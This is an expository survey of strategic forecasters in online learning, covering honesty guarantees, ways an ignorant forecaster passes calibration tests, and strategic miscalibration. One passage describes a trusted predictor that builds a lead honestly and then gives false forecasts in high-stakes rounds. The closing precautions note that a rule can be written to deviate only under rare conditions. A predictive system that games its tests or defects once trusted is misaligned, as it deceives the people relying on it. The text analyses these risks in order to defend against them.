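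The honesty guarantee assumes that forecasters care only about their share in the next round, but someone competing for a prize at the end has different incentives. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, imagine a contest over a single event with a true probability of 0.5. Alice forecasts 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. The lowest squared loss wins, so Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. Alice is the best forecaster, but she can win only by exaggerating, for example by reporting 0 or 1. The winner of a real contest, a 2017 basketball forecasting competition on the website Kaggle, admitted skewing his predictions.

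Frongillo and colleagues prove that a family of standard algorithms, including exponential weights, keeps far-sighted forecasters approximately honest. A report too far from the forecaster's belief is worse for her than some other report, whatever her rivals do. The permitted distance shrinks like 1/√T, so the learner's regret against the forecasters' actual beliefs still grows only like √T.

In *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025) used lotteries to solve the open problem of getting exact honesty from far-sighted forecasters. For each past round, their algorithm picks one forecaster at random and gives that forecaster a penalty point with probability 1/2 + loss/4, where loss is the forecaster's loss in that round. The learner follows whoever has the fewest points. The algorithm repeats all the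 draws before the next round. A forecast affects only its own round's lottery, and a lower expected loss always improves the forecaster's chance of being followed. With K forecasters and T rounds, the regret is of order √(KT), apart from a logarithmic factor. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that exact honesty makes this dependence on K unavoidable.

In *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023), the learner chooses several forecasters in each round. One algorithm combines several copies of Weighted-Score Update, and under it a forecaster does best by reporting exactly what she believes. The other adds random noise to each forecaster's total loss and picks those with the lowest results, and it guarantees only that a forecaster's best report is close to her belief. The two had similar regret when tested on the 284 games of the 2022–23 football season, choosing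 five forecasters at a time. But the second algorithm's guarantee is weak over so few games, since it allows a forecaster's best report to differ from her belief by up to 0.16 with 20 forecasters and 0.26 with 100.

| | What forecasters want | Learner's loss | Honesty | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughgarden and Schrijvers | high weight | absolute | exact, with a proper rule for the weights | proportional to T in the worst case |
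| Freeman and colleagues | a large share in the next round | any bounded proper loss | exact | at most 2√(T ln K) |
| Frongillo and colleagues | selection in any later rounds | squared | approximate | order √T |
| Komiyama and colleagues | selection in any later rounds | any bounded strictly proper loss | exact | order √(KT), with a logarithmic factor |
| Sadeghi and Fazel | a place among those chosen next | squared | exact or approximate | order √T for a fixed pool |

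The negative result in the first row does not contradict the others, because it concerns absolute loss rather than proper losses. The results for far-sighted forecasters also require that the forecasters regard the events as independent. Every row assumes that forecasters care only about influence or selection, not about what the learner does with their forecasts.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

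An honest forecaster may still be ignorant, so a user may want to test her before relying on her. A simple test compares her average forecast with the frequency of rain. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows how she can pass it without any knowledge. She first forecasts 0.5. After that, she forecasts 1 whenever her past forecasts add up to less than the number of rainy days so far, and 0 whenever they add up to more. The two totals never differ by more than 0.5, so after 1,000 days her average forecast is within 0.0005 of the frequency of rain. If rainy and dry days alternate, starting with rain, she is completely wrong on every day after the first and still passes.

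Calibration is a more demanding standard. It requires rain on about 30% of the days with a forecast of about 0.3, and likewise for every other forecast. Someone who knows the true probabilities will be calibrated in the long run. But Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster without this knowledge can achieve the same, whatever the sequence of outcomes, by choosing forecasts partly at random. Olszewski and Sandroni's *A Nonmanipulable Test* (2009) describes the result as good news for a forecaster who wants to be calibrated and bad news for someone testing her.

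The randomness is essential because an opponent who could predict the forecasts could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 0.5 and keep it dry otherwise. A later procedure, simpler than Foster and Vohra's, shows how randomising helps. The forecaster uses only the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and records how often it rained after each. Forecasts of 0 can't have been too high, nor forecasts of 1 too low. So either some value has been exactly right, or there are two neighbouring values of which the lower has been too low and the upper too high.

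Suppose she has forecast a 0.3 chance of rain on 100 days and a 0.4 chance on another 100, and it rained on 35 days in each group. She tosses a fair coin to choose between the two forecasts for the next day. If it rains, either the error in her record for 0.3 grows by 0.7 or the error for 0.4 shrinks by 0.6. If it stays dry, either the error for 0.3 shrinks by 0.3 or the error for 0.4 grows by 0.4. In both cases the combined error grows by only 0.05 on average, and a finer scale of forecasts makes this smaller. She needs no information about the weather, but the weather must not depend on her coin.

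Olszewski and Sandroni's 2008 paper gives a general proof that a better test would not solve the problem. The proof uses a game in which an opponent chooses the sequence of outcomes, possibly at random, and the forecaster chooses a theory, meaning a rule that gives the probability of rain after every possible history. The forecaster wins if the theory passes the test. If she knew the probabilities with which the opponent chooses, she could announce them as her theory. She would then pass as often as a true expert does, which for a good test might be at least 95% of the time. By the minimax theorem of game theory, a player who can do this well against any strategy she knows in advance also has a single random strategy that does almost as well against all of them. So an ignorant forecaster who picks a theory at random, with the right probabilities, passes almost 95% of the time on every sequence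 of outcomes.

Two kinds of test meet the argument's technical conditions. One kind uses only the forecasts the forecaster actually made, however many there are. The other can use her whole theory but must produce a result by a deadline fixed in advance. *Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) gives an example of the second kind, in which the forecaster passes if her theory gave what happened a higher probability than the tester's benchmark theory did. Suppose the test lasts ten days and the benchmark treats each day as a fair coin toss, so each of the 1,024 possible sequences has a probability of 1/1,024. The ignorant forecaster picks one sequence at random, declares it impossible and gives each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. She beats the benchmark unless that one sequence occurs, so she passes with a probability of 99.9%.

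Her advantage in logarithmic loss is only about 0.001. The tester could require a larger margin, but then a true expert would fail if the weather behaved like a fair coin, because nobody can be expected to beat a correct benchmark.

Testing several forecasters together helps if at least one of them is informed. Pomatto cites work by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that compares two forecasters by the probabilities they gave to what happened. Joint testing doesn't help if all the forecasters are ignorant, because even without coordinating, they can each produce false theories that will probably pass any joint test that rarely fails a true expert.

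### Tests that can expose an ignorant forecaster

The 2009 test by Olszewski and Sandroni requires a complete theory in advance and sets no deadline for acceptance. A simplified version uses only dry spells. The tester uses the forecaster's theory to calculate a day *t* for which the theory implies less than a 1% chance that it will stay dry until day *t* and then rain at some later time. If that happens, the tester rejects the theory. A true expert fails with a probability below 1%. But however an ignorant forecaster randomises, some dry spell would last past day *t* for nearly every theory she might pick. If such a spell occurs and then ends, she will almost certainly fail.

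To do the calculation for day *t*, the tester needs to know what the forecaster would predict after a thousand dry days, even if no such spell ever occurs. Daily forecasts don't contain this information.

The protection is weak because the forecaster fails only in a world with an extraordinarily long dry spell. The full test covers many more sequences, but Olszewski and Sandroni prove only that no random strategy is safe on every sequence. They do not claim that the test would probably reject an ignorant forecaster, or that a theory that passes is close to the truth, and they don't confidently recommend using it.

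Assumptions about the world allow stronger tests. Suppose everyone accepts that rain has the same unknown chance each day, independently of other days. Pomatto's test then compares the expert with a Bayesian who starts with a prior over the possible values of that chance. With a uniform prior and 1,000 days, an expert who correctly announces a chance of 0.3 beats the Bayesian about 99% of the time, because the Bayesian has to learn the value from the data. Someone who names a chance at random passes only about 7% of the time, because her number must be within about 0.04 of the observed frequency.

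Pomatto proves that such a test exists exactly when some prior leads the Bayesian to forecasts that differ enough from those of every permitted theory. This condition fails if forecasters may also express uncertainty about the chance, because an ignorant forecaster can then announce the benchmark itself. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) reports that, in its setting, infinite data can separate informed from uninformed forecasters, but no finite amount can. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that a tester who knows the world is this simple can estimate the chance of rain from the data without consulting an expert.

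### When calibration penalises honesty

Calibration measures can also penalise forecasters who do know the probabilities. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which days come in blocks of three. A fair coin decides whether it rains on the first day, the second is always dry, and the third is always rainy. An honest forecaster who knows this predicts 0.5, 0 and 1. After 1,000 blocks, the number of rainy days among the 1,000 with a forecast of 0.5 typically differs from 500 by about 16 by chance, and most calibration measures penalise her for this.

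A strategic forecaster can avoid the penalty by giving one false forecast in each block. If the first day is rainy, she forecasts 0.5 again for the second day, which she knows will be dry. If the first day is dry, she forecasts 0.5 again for the third day, which she knows will be rainy. Exactly half of her 0.5 forecasts are then followed by rain, so she is perfectly calibrated. But her squared loss over the 1,000 blocks is 500, compared with 250 for the honest forecaster.

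This incentive also arises without special patterns, for example when events are independent and their probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Haghtalab and colleagues show that over T such events, an honest forecaster's smooth calibration error, a common measure, grows like √T, while a strategic forecaster can keep it to a power of the logarithm of T.

One proposed remedy is to calculate smooth calibration error on a random subset of the rounds and average the result over all possible subsets. A false forecast on the third day then often fails to offset the first day's luck, because the subset may include only one of those days. Under this measure, an honest forecaster's expected penalty is at most a constant factor above the lowest achievable. This limits the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it.

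A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated while withholding information. Suppose a forecaster knows each day whether the wind will fail, which happens on 30% of days, and earns a commission whenever a grid operator buys backup power. The operator buys if the forecast chance of failure is at least 0.5. The forecaster gives 0.5 on every day the wind will fail and on an equal number of days when it won't, and 0 on the rest. These forecasts are calibrated, but the operator buys backup on 60% of days instead of 30%. Their average squared loss is 0.15 per day, while that of honest forecasts would be 0.

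Proper scoring rules avoid rewarding either kind of distortion, but a high loss under them can mean that the forecaster is ignorant or that the events are unpredictable. An honest forecaster of fair coin tosses has a squared loss of 0.25 on every toss, even though nobody could do better. To tell which explanation is right, the user needs other forecasts of the same events.

### Spending an earned lead

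A predictor may forecast honestly for years and then use the resulting influence for some other purpose. Proper scoring does not prevent this. Lying lowers a predictor's expected score, which deters a predictor that wants to gain weight, but one with a large lead can lose some weight and still be influential.

The regret bound does limit the total damage. With two predictors and 1,000 rounds, a learner using exponential weights never ends up more than 18.6 behind the honest rival, no matter what the leader does or when. The most the learner can lose to that rival because of the leader is therefore its earlier gain on the rival plus 18.6. In the earlier example of a leader that turns bad, the learner first gained about 80 on the other predictor and then lost about 81.

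But the regret bound doesn't restrict when the leader makes its errors, which matters when some rounds are more important than others. Suppose the learner scores every forecast between 0 and 1, but an error in certain rounds does 100 times as much harm as an error in the rest. A leader that is 50 ahead has about 98% of the weight. If it gives a completely wrong forecast in one of the important rounds and the rival is right, the learner suffers 98 units of harm, while the leader's lead falls only from 50 to 49. The leader can do this 50 times before the rival catches up, causing about 4,100 units of harm in total. The regret in the recorded scores stays within its bound throughout.

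The learner could multiply each loss by the stakes, but it would then have to lower the learning rate by a factor of 100 to allow for the larger range. At that rate, a lead of 50 earned in ordinary rounds gives the leader only 51% of the weight. The learner would be much safer against betrayal but would gain almost nothing from the leader's skill. Fixed share, which redistributes some weight in every round, lets a rival take over sooner after repeated errors, but it can't prevent the first error.

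The honest-reporting algorithms don't solve this problem either, because they assume that forecasters want only to be selected. Under Weighted-Score Update with two predictors and 1,000 rounds, one completely wrong forecast lowers a forecaster's share only from 98% to 97.95%. That loss is enough to keep a forecaster honest if she wants only influence, but it won't deter one who has something else to gain from a single false forecast.

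### Precautions

Anyone who collects probability forecasts should score them with a proper rule, such as squared or logarithmic loss, and tell the forecasters which one. Payments that fall in proportion to each forecaster's loss preserve the incentive to be honest, but a single prize for the best total recreates Alice's problem even with squared loss. If the user's actual loss is the absolute error, a proper score will sometimes favour the wrong forecaster, as the 900-round example shows.

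Forecasters should also face the same cases. Otherwise, one who forecasts only near-certain events will have a lower loss than a better forecaster who also takes hard cases. When all forecast the same cases, an honest rival with the same information would soon expose the supplier who overstates the risk on calm days. This works only if at least one forecaster is informed and independent of the others, so a competent rival is worth keeping in the pool even when the leader seems far superior.

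Where possible, the user should obtain the full forecasting rule before the events, such as in a computer program, instead of one forecast at a time. The supplier then can't decide later when to deviate, and the user can run the rule on cases that haven't happened yet, especially those with high stakes. The user should keep the choice of cases secret. Olszewski and Sandroni show that to pass, an ignorant forecaster needs to know the test, or at least the odds that the tester will choose it, because no random strategy passes every test. But a rule written to deviate only under some rare condition will still look sound unless the user happens to try that condition.
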